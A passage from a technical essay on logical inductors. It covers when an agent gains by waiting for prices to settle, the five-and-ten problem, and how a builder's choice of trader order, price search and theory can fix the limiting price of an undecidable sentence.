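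A related theorem, no expected net update, shows that the price of a sentence on day n approaches the day-n expectation of its price on a later day. An agent therefore can't predict that the price will rise, since the present price would already reflect the rise. But waiting can be valuable even if the expected net movement is zero. Suppose the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7 has a price of 0.1, and the digit will be known by the later day. The price will then rise by 0.9 with a probability of one in ten, and otherwise fall by 0.1, so the expected change is zero but the expected size of the change is 0.18. An agent that decides now abstains and gets 0, while one that waits gets +10 one time in ten, which averages to 1.

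With a single fixed sentence, the movements themselves die out, and so does the inductor's expectation of them. This follows from two published theorems. Let f be a schedule of delays, so that on day n the agent considers waiting until day f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues require that f(n) is later than n and that the time needed to compute f(n) is at most polynomial in f(n) itself. The functions n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ all qualify. Let Mₙ be the size of the price movement over the delay:

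Mₙ = |P_f(n)(φ) − Pₙ(φ)|.

The price of φ converges, so Mₙ tends to 0. A program computes the inductor's prices, so each Mₙ is the result of a finite computation. The theory can verify that computation, so Mₙ has the same value in every completion. The second theorem, expectation coherence, then implies that the expectations Eₙ(Mₙ) cannot exceed the values of Mₙ in the limit, so they tend to 0 too. By the bound above, the expected gain from waiting until day f(n) also tends to 0.

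So if waiting until day f(n) lowers the agent's utility by any fixed amount, then after some day the agent expects to do better by acting on the current price than by waiting. This holds even if the delay grows exponentially. It doesn't apply to waiting until a proof arrives, because no program can compute the day of the proof for every sentence.

The argument also depends on keeping the sentence fixed. An agent that faces a new digit of π every day may always have good reason to wait. And the result concerns the long run, so it guarantees nothing about waiting on day 100. If a proof of φ is due on day 101, waiting one more day may be very valuable.

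The derivation does not require φ to be undecidable. The price of a theorem also settles near 1, and it may stay nearly constant for a long time before a proof is found. So the agent can't conclude from a stable price that no proof will be found.

### Sentences about the agent's own action

So far the agent has used the same price of φ to evaluate acting and abstaining. This assumes that φ doesn't depend on what the agent does. "PA is consistent", the continuum hypothesis and the bare symbol *b* all meet this condition, but it is easy to construct an undecidable sentence that doesn't. The sentence "the agent acts on day n" is decidable, because the agent's choice is a finite computation. But let S be the sentence "PA is consistent if and only if the agent acts on day n". If the agent acts, PA proves that S is equivalent to "PA is consistent", and if the agent abstains, PA proves that S is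 equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". S is undecidable in PA in both cases.

Suppose that "PA is consistent" has a price of 0.9 and that the agent makes the usual decision with S in place of φ. If the price of S is 0.1, acting appears to be worth −3.5, so the agent abstains. S is then equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", so 0.1 is the right price. If the price of S is 0.9, acting appears to be worth 8.5, so the agent acts, and 0.9 is the right price. Each price therefore confirms itself, but at 0.1 the agent misses an action that would have been worth 8.5 according to its own price for "PA is consistent".

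A natural fix is for the agent to evaluate acting by the conditional price of S given that it acts. That price should be 0.9 even if the agent is going to abstain, but nothing forces it to be. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) illustrates why with the five-and-ten problem.

In this problem, an agent chooses between 5 and 10, and its utility is the number it chooses. It uses a logical inductor to compare its expected utilities conditional on taking 5 and on taking 10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent always takes 5, even though it seems obvious that it should learn to take 10.

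The construction depends on conditional contracts, which are bets that are void if their condition is false. A trader can make one from ordinary shares. To bet on A given B at a price of 0.2, it buys a share of "A and B" and sells a fifth of a share of B. If B is false, both are worthless, so no money changes hands. If B is true, the trader gains 80 cents when A is true and loses 20 cents when A is false.

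Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It uses conditional contracts to hold the expected utility of taking 5 at the correct value and the expected utility of taking 10 below that. The agent therefore takes 5. The trader loses nothing on its contracts about taking 5, because it priced them correctly. It badly mispriced the contracts about taking 10, but these are void because the agent didn't take 10. The trader keeps its wealth and does the same thing in the next round. Traders who know better can't profit by correcting the price, because their contracts about taking 10 are void too.

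The same construction could trap an agent whose utility depends on the continuum hypothesis, even though the agent's choices do not affect the hypothesis. Suppose the agent evaluates acting by the price of the hypothesis given that it acts. If a wealthy trader holds that conditional price at 0.1, the agent abstains, which voids the contracts. The agent could keep abstaining even if the unconditional price were 0.9. For a sentence unrelated to the agent's action, the unconditional price is safer because it does not depend on a condition that the agent's own choice makes false.

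A commenter on Garrabrant's post points out that the original example has a simple solution. The theory easily proves that taking 10 leads to a utility of 10, so an inductor whose prices, including conditional prices, reflected such proofs from the start would get the right answer. The commenter adds that the example is meant to illustrate harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

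Garrabrant considers a partial remedy in which the agent takes every action with some small probability ε. The contracts about taking 10 then sometimes come due, the misleading trader loses money, and the agent learns to take 10 in at least about a 1 − ε fraction of rounds. Having the inductor give the untaken action a positive probability, as another commenter suggests, is not enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent takes the action.

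An agent that explores at random may eventually take a disastrous action if it makes many decisions. Random actions may also have different consequences from deliberate ones. Garrabrant gives a variant in which the agent gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one if the inductor predicts that it will take 5. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so a random choice doesn't change the prediction. Taking 10 therefore always looks slightly better in the agent's data, so the agent learns to take 10 and misses the larger reward.

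Exploration has a more basic limitation in the decision about φ. When an agent in the five-and-ten problem takes 10 at random, it sees that its utility is 10. But if φ is undecidable, an agent can act at random a thousand times and never observe a utility of +10 or −5.

### Why learning from rewards does not help

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid conditional prices. They consider maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, but reject it because of the problem with untaken actions. Randomising over actions would deal with this problem, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomise.

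In their theory, an agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for options the agent didn't choose. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for it.

A rational agent in this sense meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, it must have evidence against any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. To get that evidence, the agent follows the hypothesis in some rounds and adds up the differences between rewards and promises:

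record = sum over test rounds of (reward − promise).

The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

The two conditions solve the five-and-ten problem. Dividing the rewards by 10 makes the reward 1 for taking 10 and 0.5 for taking 5. One hypothesis always recommends taking 10 and promises a reward of 1. Its record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it, so the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be 1. Its average reward must then approach 1, so it takes 10 in almost every round. A general theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues covers this case. If the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed minimum reward in each round, its average reward will be at least the average of those minimums.

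The theory also covers uncertainty about mathematical questions whose answers later arrive. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π in round t and the other pays a known amount x. If the agent can't predict the digits, it learns to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known amount when x is above 1/2. This happens because a hypothesis that recommends the digit, with a promised reward slightly below 1/2, builds up a good record.

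If φ is undecidable, the agent cannot build up a record for a hypothesis that recommends acting. On the same 0-to-1 scale as before, abstaining has a reward of 1/3, and acting has a reward of 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. A hypothesis that recommends abstaining and promises 1/3 always has a record of 0. Testing a hypothesis that recommends acting should add "reward − promise" to its record, but no computation ever supplies the reward. Oesterheld and colleagues construct their agents with an auction in which the winning hypothesis pays what it promised and receives the reward. If the winner recommends acting here, the auction can collect the payment but cannot determine the reward.

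We could supply a substitute reward, but the agent would then learn about the substitute. Suppose acting gives a reward of 1 if φ has been proved and 0 otherwise. For an undecidable φ the reward is always 0, so the agent learns to abstain, just as it would if φ were refuted. It has learned that φ has no proof, which doesn't mean φ is false. For "PA is consistent", we could instead give a reward of 1 on every day that a search has found no contradiction. The agent would then learn to act, but each day's reward would depend only on a finite claim that PA already proves. The continuum hypothesis doesn't allow a similar substitute, because no search through finite cases could find a counterexample.

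The remaining option is to use the inductor's current price as the reward for acting. Let c be any number below the limiting price, and take the hypothesis that always recommends acting and promises c. After some day the price is always above c, so the hypothesis falls short of its promise only finitely often, and its record can't fall without limit. The agent's average reward must therefore end up at least c. Since c can be as close to the limiting price as we like, the average reward is at least the limiting price. By the same argument, abstaining guarantees at least 1/3. The agent therefore learns to act if the limiting price is above 1/3 and to abstain if it is below, which is the same policy as the original rule. It learns this policy whether the limiting price is 0.05 or 0.95.

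## Which parts of a logical inductor are left to its builder?

Two agents with the same goal and the same theory can settle on opposite choices if different inductors supply their prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor by a test on its prices, and many different price sequences pass it. Their example algorithm also leaves several details open, which anyone running it must fill in.

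The algorithm runs three routines each day. Budgeter limits what each trader can lose, TradingFirm combines the limited traders into one large trader, and MarketMaker finds prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing. These become the inductor's prices for the day, and traders can use them from then on as part of the price history.

### Budgeter

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number, and works out the trader's net worth under every surviving assignment. If today's order could take the worst case below −b, Budgeter shrinks the order until the worst case is exactly −b. Once the worst case reaches −b, the trader makes no more trades, even if later theorems show that it was right.

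Suppose a trader has a budget of $1 and, under some assignment, it has already lost 60 cents and today's order could lose another 80. The trader has only 40 cents left, so Budgeter halves the order. An exploiting trader's losses are bounded, so some whole-dollar budget is large enough that Budgeter never shrinks its orders.

Budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. A new theorem can affect prices only indirectly, by ruling out some assignments and so changing how much each trader stands to lose. The builder decides how fast the theorems arrive and in what order, and this affects which traders run out of money.

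For example, the trader who bought a share of "1+1=2" every day had a worst case of −$4.50 when the theorem arrived on day 10, so it survives only with a budget of $5 or more. If a faster process releases the theorem on day 5, the worst case never falls below −$2, and a budget of $3 is enough.

### TradingFirm

A program can list every polynomial-time trader at least once by going through all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n, the trader for each pair runs its program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, the trader makes no trades that day.

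TradingFirm runs the kth trader in the list with every budget b = 1, 2, 3, … and scales each copy's orders by

2^(−k−b).

With a budget of $1, the first trader's orders count at a quarter of their full size and the second trader's at an eighth. The 21st trader's orders count for less than a millionth as much as the first trader's. Trader k starts on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day.

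The firm can lose at most $2 in total, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If some trader exploits the market, the firm gains at least a fixed fraction of that trader's winnings, minus at most $2. The firm then exploits the market too, so if the firm can't exploit the prices, no trader in the list can.

The builder chooses the order of the list, and can put at the top either a trader who buys the continuum hypothesis below 90 cents or one who sells it above 10 cents. This leaves open how far re-ordering alone can move a limiting price. The speed of the deductive process also affects a trader's weight. In the "1+1=2" example, the copies with budgets of at least $3 have four times the combined weight of those with budgets of at least $5, so the surviving copies have four times as much weight under the faster process.

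An inductor of this kind depends on a collection of traders and a weight for each one, which sets the scale of that trader's orders. The weights resemble a Bayesian prior, which gives each hypothesis an initial probability of being the true one. But a trader's weight is not the probability that the trader is right, because several traders can be right about different things. For example, one might trade only on the fact that φ and not-φ should cost $1 together, and another only on a pattern in the digits of π.

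### MarketMaker

On day n, MarketMaker has to find prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars under any assignment of truth values. The firm's total gains then stay below $1, so it can't exploit the market. These prices are difficult to find because the firm's orders depend on them.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting prices to show that suitable prices exist. The rule adds to each sentence's trial price the number of shares that the firm would order at the trial prices (a negative number if it sells). It then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm places no order for a sentence unless it is buying at $1 or selling at $0, and neither can make a profit.

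The theorem does not guarantee that only one such set of prices exists. Suppose the firm trades only φ and orders p − 0.5 shares at a price of p, so it sells below 0.5 and buys above it. The rule then leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. If the firm instead buys below 0.3, sells above 0.7 and does nothing in between, the rule leaves every price from 0.3 to 0.7 unchanged.

The proof of Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to compute these prices, so MarketMaker searches for an approximation. It goes through the finite lists of sentences with fractions as prices, one by one, and takes the first that keeps the firm's possible gain within the limit. The order of the search therefore affects the prices, especially on early days.

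For example, suppose the firm orders 2 × (0.6 − p) shares of φ. The adjustment rule leaves only a price of 0.6 unchanged. But the limit on day 1 is 50 cents, and any price from 0.27 to 0.88 satisfies it, so one builder's search might reach 1/2 first and another's 1/3. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and the price would have to be within about 0.001 of 0.6 for the same order.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm's running time is underspecified because it depends on how the builder lists the traders and the fractions. Those two lists also affect the prices.

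### What the proof requires

The proof would work with many other settings. The last column of this table is a derivation from its steps.

| Choice | Published algorithm | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| Order of traders | Left open | Every polynomial-time trader appears |
| Weight of trader k with budget b | 2^(−k−b) | All weights are positive, and the firm's total possible loss is finite |
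| Limit on the firm's gain on day n | 2^(−n) | The limits are positive and have a finite sum |
| Order of the price search | Left open | The search reaches every finite price list |
| Price of a sentence the firm doesn't trade that day | 0 | Any computable price will do |
| Speed and order of theorems | Left open | The theorems eventually rule out exactly the assignments that conflict with the theory |
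| Class of traders | Polynomial-time | The class includes all polynomial-time traders, and a program can list it |

Garrabrant and colleagues say their framework isn't specific to polynomial time. A builder could admit only traders that run in linear time, which would give a faster but "dumber" inductor. Its prices might not satisfy the usual definition, because a slower polynomial-time trader might exploit them.

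The builder can safely enlarge the class of traders, because if no exponential-time trader exploits the prices, no polynomial-time trader does either. The builder can also add any single computable trader to the list, however slow, and the result is still a logical inductor.

### Ruining a day's prices

The builder can also override the algorithm's prices on finitely many days. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem closure under finite perturbations. The earlier example, in which someone set every price on day 23 to zero, relies on it.

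To prove this, suppose that a trader exploits the original market. We can then build a copy of it that exploits the altered market. The trader might use old prices in its calculations, so we write the original prices for day 23 into the copy's program, and the copy uses them whenever the trader would look up that day. From day 24 on, both place the same orders at the same prices, so their results differ only by a fixed amount, from gains or losses up to day 23. The copy's losses are therefore still limited and its gains still unlimited. The same argument shows that if a trader exploits the altered market, a copy of it exploits the original.

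Altering the prices afterwards has no effect on any limiting price, but altering them while the algorithm is running might. Suppose the builder overrides MarketMaker on day 23, then lets the algorithm continue from the altered history. The firm may profit from the bad prices, but only by a finite amount, and MarketMaker limits its gains again from day 24. The firm's total gain is still bounded, so the result is a logical inductor. (This is a derivation from the proof above.) But the traders now have a different price history and may place different orders, so the price of an undecidable sentence may converge to a different value. A builder could also set all the prices by hand for the first million days before starting the algorithm.

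### Where the choices wash out

None of these choices affects the limiting price of a sentence that the theory decides, because limit coherence fixes that price at 1 or 0. The choices affect only how quickly the price converges.

A trader's low weight doesn't matter in the long run. Suppose a theorem's price stayed at 90 cents after the theorem was released. Buying a share then couldn't lose money, so Budgeter wouldn't limit the size of the order. A trader whose orders count for only 2^(−40) of their full size, or about a trillionth, could double its order every day and make up for its low weight in 40 days. Its gains would soon exceed what MarketMaker allows, so the price can't stay at 90 cents.

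If φ is undecidable, some surviving assignment always makes the shares worthless. A trader with a budget of $1 can then spend only $1 on φ before Budgeter stops it. Copies with larger budgets can spend more, but their weights are smaller. After weighting, all the copies of trader k together can lose at most

2^(−k) × (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 2^(−k) dollars.

The 40th trader can therefore lose at most about two trillionths of a dollar, however long it waits. It can bet more on φ only if it first makes money on other sentences, and profits on those sentences do not show that it is right about φ.

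Logical inductors over the same theory can assign different limiting prices to an undecidable sentence, because the effects of their builders' choices need not disappear in the limit. Determining how much the prices differ requires a separate theorem.

### Choosing the theory

The builder also chooses the theory whose theorems the deductive process lists. Unlike the order of the traders, this choice can completely determine a sentence's limiting price, because a sentence that is undecidable in one theory can be decidable in another.

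Suppose φ in the usual decision is "PA is consistent". If the agent's inductor is over ZFC, which proves φ, the agent eventually acts regardless of how the builder ordered the traders or the price search. If the inductor is over PA, the limiting price could be above or below 1/3, so the agent's choice may depend on those orderings.

A third builder could use PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, this theory is consistent if PA is. The price of "PA is consistent" then goes to 0 and the agent eventually abstains. Anyone who accepts that PA is consistent will think the new axiom is false, but the logical induction criterion doesn't rule it out, because the criterion tests prices against whatever theory the builder supplies.

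### Do the axioms belong to the agent's beliefs or to its goal?

If the axioms are beliefs, the builder who chooses a theory chooses what the agent takes to be true, and the agent can be wrong. If the axioms are part of the goal, replacing the theory changes the agent's goal.

For "PA is consistent", there is a good case for treating the agent's axioms as beliefs. The agent's utility depends on whether some string of symbols is a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of PA, and that question is the same whether the agent reasons in PA or ZFC. On this view, an agent that moves from PA to ZFC has accepted more premises, and an agent with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is pursuing the same goal with a false belief.

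The mathematics of conditioning fits this view. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if one starts with an inductor over an empty theory and conditions it on the axioms of PA, adding more each day, the result is a logical inductor over PA. The axioms enter the calculation just as evidence would.

In the long run, an agent that uses PA maximises its average utility over a range of completions, including some in which PA is inconsistent. Someone could object that the agent cares about what happens in all of them, so moving to ZFC would change its goal. But this doesn't fit well with a goal about actual strings of symbols. If PA is consistent, the agent includes the completions with non-standard proofs only because PA can't rule them out.

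The argument is stronger for the bare symbol *b*. No fact could make an axiom about *b* right or wrong, so adding *b* or its negation to the theory is a stipulation.

The difference affects what the agent should agree to. If "PA is consistent" has a price of 0.4, learning whether the sentence is true before deciding raises the agent's expected utility from 1 to 4, as calculated earlier. An agent that treats axioms as beliefs should therefore welcome a reliable new axiom that settles the question.

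Now suppose the sentence is *b*, also priced at 0.4, and someone offers to toss a fair coin to decide whether to add *b* or its negation as an axiom. The agent would act if *b* were added and abstain if its negation were. The coin gives no information about *b*, so at the agent's present price, acting is still worth 1 and abstaining 0. Accepting the offer is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the agent does better to refuse it and act now.

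For the continuum hypothesis, the answer depends on whether there is a fact to learn. Together with ZFC, Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which says roughly that every set can be built in stages by explicit definitions, implies the hypothesis. An agent that thinks the hypothesis has a truth value should ask whether this axiom is true, while an agent that thinks it has none should treat the axiom like a stipulation about *b*. Conditioning the inductor on an axiom gives the same prices whether the axiom is a discovery or a stipulation, so the prices can't be used to decide which it is.

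## How far can the builder's choices move the limiting price?

The builder can give an undecidable sentence any limiting price that is a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from a theorem in *Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence*, a post listed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November newsletter (MIRI, 2016). The proof adds one trader, called Vice, to the published algorithm. Vice has a target price for the sentence and far more money than any other trader, and the price converges to the target. As far as the post's author knew, nobody had previously constructed an inductor whose limiting price for a particular undecidable sentence was known.

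The theorem covers many sentences at once, but the proof is easiest to follow for a single undecidable sentence φ. The numbers below come from working through the post's argument for a target of 0.2.

### A trader with a target

If Vice's target is a and today's price of φ is p, Vice orders a − p shares. It buys when the price is below the target and sells when the price is above it, and its order shrinks to zero as the price approaches the target. The table shows one day's results for a target of 0.2. The last column averages the two cases, weighting "true" by the target, 0.2, and "false" by 0.8.

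| Price | Vice's order | Result if φ is true | Result if φ is false | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | buys 0.1 | +0.09 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | sells 0.3 | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | sells 0.7 | −0.07 | +0.63 | 0.49 |

Each day's weighted result is the square of the gap between the price and the target, so it is never negative. A share bought at p gains 1 − p if φ is true and loses p if φ is false, so its weighted value is a(1 − p) − (1 − a)p = a − p. Vice orders a − p shares, which makes the day's weighted result (a − p)².

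Vice joins TradingFirm, the routine that combines all the traders' orders. Vice's orders count at full size, and Budgeter does not limit its losses. The other traders keep their usual weights and budgets. MarketMaker can set prices for the enlarged firm as before, because Vice's orders vary continuously with the price.

Vice's gains are limited. MarketMaker lets the whole firm gain at most $1 over all days, under any assignment. The other traders can lose at most $2 in total, under any assignment that survives. Whatever the firm gains and the others lose is the most that Vice can have gained, so

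Vice's gain ≤ 1 + 2 = 3 dollars.

On every day, some surviving assignment makes φ true and another makes it false, because φ is undecidable. The $3 limit therefore holds in both cases, however long trading goes on.

Vice's losses are limited too. Let T be its total result so far if φ is true, and F its total if φ is false. The weighted total 0.2T + 0.8F is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. If Vice is far behind in one case, it must be ahead in the other, and it can't be ahead by more than $3. This gives

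T ≥ −(0.8 × 3)/0.2 = −12 and F ≥ −(0.2 × 3)/0.8 = −0.75.

So Vice can lose at most $12 if φ is true and 75 cents if φ is false.

Now suppose the price stayed at 0.1 from the first day. Vice would buy a tenth of a share each day and gain 9 cents a day in the case where φ is true. After 34 days it would be $3.06 ahead, just over the $3 limit. If the price got stuck at 0.1 later on, Vice might already be as much as $12 behind in the case where φ is true. It would then need to gain more than $15 to pass the limit, which would take 167 days.

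The same bounds control every other way of missing the target. T and F are both at most 3, so their weighted total is as well:

(0.2 − p₁)² + (0.2 − p₂)² + (0.2 − p₃)² + … ≤ 3,

where pₙ is the price on day n. A price that is 0.1 or more away from the target uses up at least 0.01 of this total, so it can be that far away on at most 300 days. It can be 0.01 or more away on at most 30,000 days. For every margin the number of exceptions is finite, which means that the price converges to 0.2.

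For a general target a, the limits on Vice's losses are 3(1 − a)/a if φ is true and 3a/(1 − a) if φ is false. With a target of one in a million, the first limit is about $3 million, which is still finite, so the argument works unchanged. At a target of exactly 0, there is no such limit and the argument fails. It has to fail there because non-dogmatism rules out a limiting price of 0.

The target a can also be irrational, provided a program can approximate it to any accuracy, as it can for 1/π. On day n, Vice uses an approximation within 2^(−n) of a. The weighted result for that day can then be negative, but never below −2^(−n), so the errors reduce the weighted total by at most $1 over all days. Vice's losses remain bounded and the price still converges to a.

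Most real numbers between 0 and 1 can't be limiting prices, though. A commenter on Scott Garrabrant's 2016 post *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out that there are only countably many logical inductors, and so only countably many limits. Each inductor is a computable sequence of prices, and there are only countably many programs. But every interval between 0 and 1, however short, contains a limiting price the builder can achieve.

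### Is it still a logical inductor?

Vice distorts the market on purpose, but no other trader profits from this without limit, because Vice's losses are the only new source of money and they are bounded.

Take any trader from the list with any budget. Its weighted gain equals the firm's gain, minus Vice's result, minus the results of all the others. For a target of 0.2, that is at most

1 + 12 + 2 = 15 dollars.

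The third trader with a budget of $2 has a weight of 2^(−5), or 1/32, so it can gain at most $15 × 32 = $480 before weighting. The limit is much higher for traders further down the list, but always finite. If some trader exploited the market, its copy with a large enough budget would gain without limit. No copy can do that, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

Vice doesn't exploit it either. Its losses are bounded, as an exploiter's must be, but so are its gains.

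A trader can bet that 0.2 is too low by buying from Vice, but only until the trader's own budget runs out. All such traders together can lose at most $2, and Vice can always sell them more.

The other properties of logical inductors hold as usual, because the theorems about them apply to every market that satisfies the criterion. Suppose that φ is "PA is consistent", the theory is PA and Vice's target is 0.2. The inductor still becomes confident that PA has no contradiction up to any given length. Limit coherence gives "PA is inconsistent" a limiting price of 0.8, and "ZFC is consistent" a limiting price of at most 0.2. In the long run, the inductor predicts digits of π as well as before, and no one could tell from its record on questions that PA can settle that its builder chose the price.

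### Two agents with the same goal

In the running decision, acting is worth 15p − 5 at a price of p, so the agent acts above 1/3 and abstains below it. One agent has an inductor whose Vice has a target of 0.2, and another agent has an inductor whose Vice has a target of 0.8. Both inductors have the same theory, deductive process and list of ordinary traders.

In the limit, the first agent values acting at 15 × 0.2 − 5 = −2 and abstains. The second values it at 15 × 0.8 − 5 = 7 and acts. The first agent forgoes 7 in expected utility by the second's prices, and the second loses 2 by the first's. No proof from their theory will show which agent is right, and no trader can make unlimited profits from either inductor.

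We can also bound how often each agent departs from its eventual choice. The first agent acts only if the price is at least 1/3, and so at least 0.133 above its target. Each such day uses up at least 0.0178 of the total of 3, so there are at most 168 of them. The second agent abstains only if the price is at least 0.467 below its target, which can happen on at most 13 days. These bounds don't limit when such days occur, so either agent may still change its choice very late.

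A builder could also set the target at exactly 1/3, and the agent's choice might then never settle.

### Does re-ordering the traders have the same effect?

Unlike any trader in the published algorithm, Vice has no budget and its trades count at full size. The post's proof therefore does not settle whether changing the order of the ordinary traders can move the price as far.

Ordinary versions of Vice are already on the list. The rule "order a − p shares" takes very little time to compute, so every fraction a between 0 and 1 is the target of some polynomial-time trader. The price can settle at the target of at most one of them. Suppose it settles at 0.5. The trader with a target of 0.8 buys about 0.3 of a share a day at about 50 cents a share, which adds about 15 cents a day to its loss in the case where φ is false. The trader with a target of 0.2 sells about as much, and its loss grows at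 the same rate in the case where φ is true. Budgeter stops both of them when their budgets run out.

A trader's presence therefore doesn't determine the price. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* proves more generally that if a trader cannot exploit a sequence of prices, those prices can be represented as the prices of a market in which the trader takes part. The rest of the market takes the opposite side of each of the trader's trades. A market that includes a trader with a target of 0.2 can therefore have a price of 0.5, as long as other traders keep trading against it. In the post's construction, the other traders can't afford to keep doing this.

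The post's argument fails if the copy has an ordinary budget. The firm's accounts limit the copy's *weighted* gain to $3, but if the copy is the kth trader with a budget of b dollars, its unweighted gain can be 2^(k+b) times as large, and so can its losses. With a target of 0.2, the first trader with a budget of $1 might have to survive losses of 12 × 4 = $48. A larger budget doesn't help, because the weight falls as the budget rises, and the possible loss is always larger than the budget. With a budget of $5, the possible loss is 12 × 64 = $768.

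The builder can get around this by using the first few places on the list. The following argument is derived from the published algorithm and goes beyond the post's proof. A patient version of Vice makes no trades until day 11 and then orders 0.2 − p shares every day. Many programs compute this trader, because adding instructions that have no effect makes a new program for the same rule. The builder puts ten of these programs in the first ten places on the list and leaves the usual weights, budgets and limits unchanged.

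Trader k starts on day k, so only the patient traders are active for the first ten days, and they do nothing. This has two effects. MarketMaker allows the firm to gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so from day 11 on the firm can gain at most

2^(−11) + 2^(−12) + 2^(−13) + … = 1/1024 of a dollar.

The ordinary traders start at the 11th place, where the weights are small, so together they can lose at most 2/1024 of a dollar. All the copies of the patient traders together can therefore gain at most 3/1024 of a dollar after weighting, or about 0.3 cents.

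Budgeter can shrink the traders' orders but never turns a purchase into a sale, so their weighted result each day is still zero or more. By the same reasoning as before, the most they can lose is four times the most they can gain. That maximum loss is 12/1024 of a dollar, or about 1.2 cents.

Budgeter never shrinks the copies' orders. The copies with a budget of $1 would be the first to reach their limit. All the copies make identical trades until then, so every copy would be down by at least $1 at that point. Their weights add up to 1023/1024, so their combined weighted loss would be at least 1023/1024 of a dollar. But that loss can't exceed 1.2 cents, so no copy ever reaches its limit, and they all trade at full strength forever.

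The squared gaps between the price and 0.2 now sum to at most 3/1023 from day 11 on. No single gap can exceed the square root of that number, about 0.054, so from day 11 the price stays between 0.14 and 0.26, and it converges to 0.2. An agent facing the running decision therefore abstains every day from day 11. If the patient traders target 0.8 instead, the price stays above 0.74 and the agent acts on each of those days.

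For other targets the builder may need more than ten places, because the possible losses are larger when the target is close to 0 or 1. The number needed is always finite, so reordering the list can produce any fraction strictly between 0 and 1 as the limiting price of φ.

We don't need a new proof that the result is a logical inductor, because it is the published algorithm with one of the orders it allows. The builder doesn't need to know that φ is undecidable. If φ turns out to be a theorem, the patient traders run out of money some time after the deductive process releases it, and the price goes to 1. Since the guarantee from day 11 on holds only while φ remains open, it doesn't conflict with the earlier result that no program can compute a settling day for every sentence.

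The builder in this derivation ordered the programs to get a particular price. The argument doesn't determine where the price would settle if the builder listed them in an ordinary way, such as from shortest to longest.

### Several sentences at once

The builder can choose limiting prices for several related sentences together, as long as the prices are coherent. One example is the continuum hypothesis and the rival claim from the first section, that the set of real numbers is one size larger than the hypothesis says. ZFC proves that exactly one of three cases holds: the hypothesis is true, the rival claim is true, or neither is.

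Vice can have a target for each of the three sentences, such as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. It waits until the deductive process has established that exactly one of them holds, and then trades all three by the same rule as before. Its average result each day over the three possible outcomes, weighted by the targets, is the sum of the squares of the gaps between target and price, so all three prices must converge to their targets. Another builder can use 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Vice can then lose as much as 3 × 0.95/0.05 = $57 if the continuum hypothesis is true, but the loss is still bounded. So both of the coherent pairs of prices given earlier, 0.3 with 0.4 and 0.05 with 0.9, are the limiting prices of actual inductors over ZFC.

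The general theorem extends this to any finite list of sentences. For any such list, any probability distribution over the completions of the theory and any margin of error, some logical inductor's limiting prices for the listed sentences are all within that margin of the sentences' probabilities under the distribution. In mathematical terms, the set of limits is dense under weak convergence.

The proof divides the completions into groups according to which sentences on the list are true in them. Ten sentences give at most 1,024 groups. Vice gets a positive target for each group that the theory allows, as close as necessary to the group's probability. The two can't always be equal, because the distribution might give some group a probability of 0 and Vice's targets must be positive.

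The post proves all this for universal inductors, which give probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s and receive no theorems. *What are universal inductors again* explains that we can turn one into an inductor over PA or ZFC by letting each bit stand for a sentence and conditioning on the bits that correspond to the theorems proved so far. According to a remark in the post, the density result carries over to ordinary logical inductors by conditioning.

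Conditioning on the theorems of PA can change the price that Vice has fixed. Suppose a universal inductor gives φ a limiting probability of 0.2 and gives 0.01 to all the theorems of PA being true together. If 0.009 of that 0.01 goes to cases where φ is true and 0.001 to cases where φ is false, then φ has a probability of 0.9 after conditioning. Vice controls only finitely many probabilities before conditioning, but PA has infinitely many theorems, so Vice may not control φ's probability afterward.

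The author also mentions a second route, applying the proofs directly to ordinary inductors with a few changes. The derivations above take this route. They use only the firm's accounts and the fact that neither case of φ is ever ruled out, both of which hold over PA or ZFC without conditioning.

### What the builder cannot reach

The density theorem fails if we ask for agreement on everything at once. The post illustrates this with sets of natural numbers. Given an infinite set and any number n, some finite set agrees with the infinite one on the first n numbers, but any finite set still differs from it on infinitely many others.

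For an inductor over PA, the analogous target is true arithmetic, the completion that contains exactly the sentences true of the ordinary natural numbers. The density theorem implies that, for any finite list of arithmetical sentences, some inductor has a limiting price above 0.999 for every true sentence on the list and below 0.001 for every false one. But every inductor over PA assigns probability 0 to true arithmetic itself.

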